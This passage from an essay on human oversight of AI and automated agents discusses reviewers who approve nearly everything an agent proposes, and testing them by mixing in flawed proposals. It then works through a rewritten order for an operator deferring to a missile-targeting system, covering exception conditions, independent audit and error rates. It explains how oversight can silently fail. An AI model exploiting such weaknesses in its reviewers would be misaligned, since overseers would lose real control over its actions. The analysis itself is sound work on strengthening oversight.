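Reserving a decision for a person achieves little if she approves whatever the agent proposes. The trial in which analysts followed the agent in 86% of their choices gives some reason to expect this. Pistillo and colleagues therefore suggest mixing deliberately flawed proposals in with the real ones and measuring how many the reviewer rejects. Similarly, American clinical laboratories must process patients' samples alongside others whose results the regulator knows but the laboratory doesn't.

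In the documents that Pistillo and colleagues cite, Anthropic says it "did not run extensive evaluations" of its human review step, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work.

The share of flawed proposals that a reviewer rejects can be misleading on its own. Suppose two reviewers each see 20 flawed proposals and 20 sound ones, and both reject 18 of the flawed ones, or 90%. One also rejects two of the sound proposals, while the other rejects 16. The second reviewer rejects most proposals, whether flawed or sound. A company should therefore publish the share of sound proposals rejected alongside the share of flawed ones.

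The test also suits frequent decisions better than rare ones. A reviewer who rejects all 30 flawed proposals in a test has shown only that she probably misses fewer than about 10% (by the 3/*n* rule). If the company makes a dozen major decisions a year, 30 test proposals would outnumber the real ones. Reviewers would come to suspect a test, and Pistillo and colleagues note that people behave differently when they do. For rare decisions, having the reviewer write down her own view before she sees the agent's might work better.

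### The order, rewritten

A version of the commander's order that meets these conditions might read:

> The purpose of this order is to stop missiles from reaching the city.
>
> 1. Until 2 p.m., and only in the sea sector, fire at any object that the system marks as hostile if the second radar shows it moving faster than any aircraft we expect there. Treat all other marks as advice, and ask me before firing at anything that may have people aboard.
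> 2. Stop following the system if anyone updates it, the battery moves, heavy rain starts, or I tell you that the expected traffic has changed.
> 3. Hold fire if the second radar contradicts the mark, the object sends a friendly identification signal, or anyone reports a lost aircraft in the sector.
> 4. You may stop following the system at any time without being disciplined. Tell me if you do, and the next battery will cover the sector.
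> 5. Before the shift, classify recorded tracks without seeing the marks, and practise responding to the signals in clause 3.
> 6. An officer outside my command will check every shot, and a random sample of the other marks, against flight records. She may end this order.

The operator now has several things to watch for, but judging by the earlier figures for the second radar, she still usually defers without checking whether the system is right. Out of 10,000 tracks, the system marks 5,000 as hostile, and 100 of those marks are wrong. The radar contradicts 40 of the wrong marks and 245 of the correct ones. So she holds fire on 285 marks, about 6%, and fires at the other 94%.

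So she still mostly defers to the system, but she checks whether the conditions for relying on it hold. Similarly, a driver goes through a green light without wondering whether it is working, but stops for a siren. This is close to Lange's rule of deferring unless one of a few exceptions applies. She no longer promises to follow *every* instruction, and it was that promise that made the original agreement so hard to defend.

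The commander may not want all of clause 3. Relying on the radar means letting through about six hostile objects for every wrongful shot it prevents. That is worthwhile only if a wrongful shot is more than six times as bad as a missed missile, which may not be true above a crowded city. He could drop the radar from the list and keep the identification signal and the reports of lost aircraft, which should raise fewer false alarms.

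He could also have an engineer connect the second radar so that a contradiction blocks the launcher automatically. This would be quicker than relying on the operator, but it would make a machine the fail-safe. Davidovic expects something like this with AI agents generally, because she finds it hard to imagine anyone overseeing them without another agent or AI tool. The problem is milder here because comparing two radar readings is a simple rule that the commander can understand and test. A second agent would need to interpret what the first one was doing, and somebody would have to decide whether to trust the second agent too.

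Clause 1 limits her deference to objects unlikely to have anyone in them. Amoroso and Tamburrini would accept a machine that fired at such objects by itself, provided states had agreed to the exception and a person could veto it. By their standard, then, she gives up little control when she accepts the marks. She no longer defers on slower objects or anything that may be crewed.

In the radar example, 60 of the 100 false marks still lead to a shot. If the speed limit works, most of those will be stray echoes or debris. But one might be a friendly jet that has a broken transponder, is flying faster than anyone expected, and hasn't been reported missing. No person will have considered that aircraft before the operator fires at it, and the officer who checks the flight records can identify it only the next day, after the shot.
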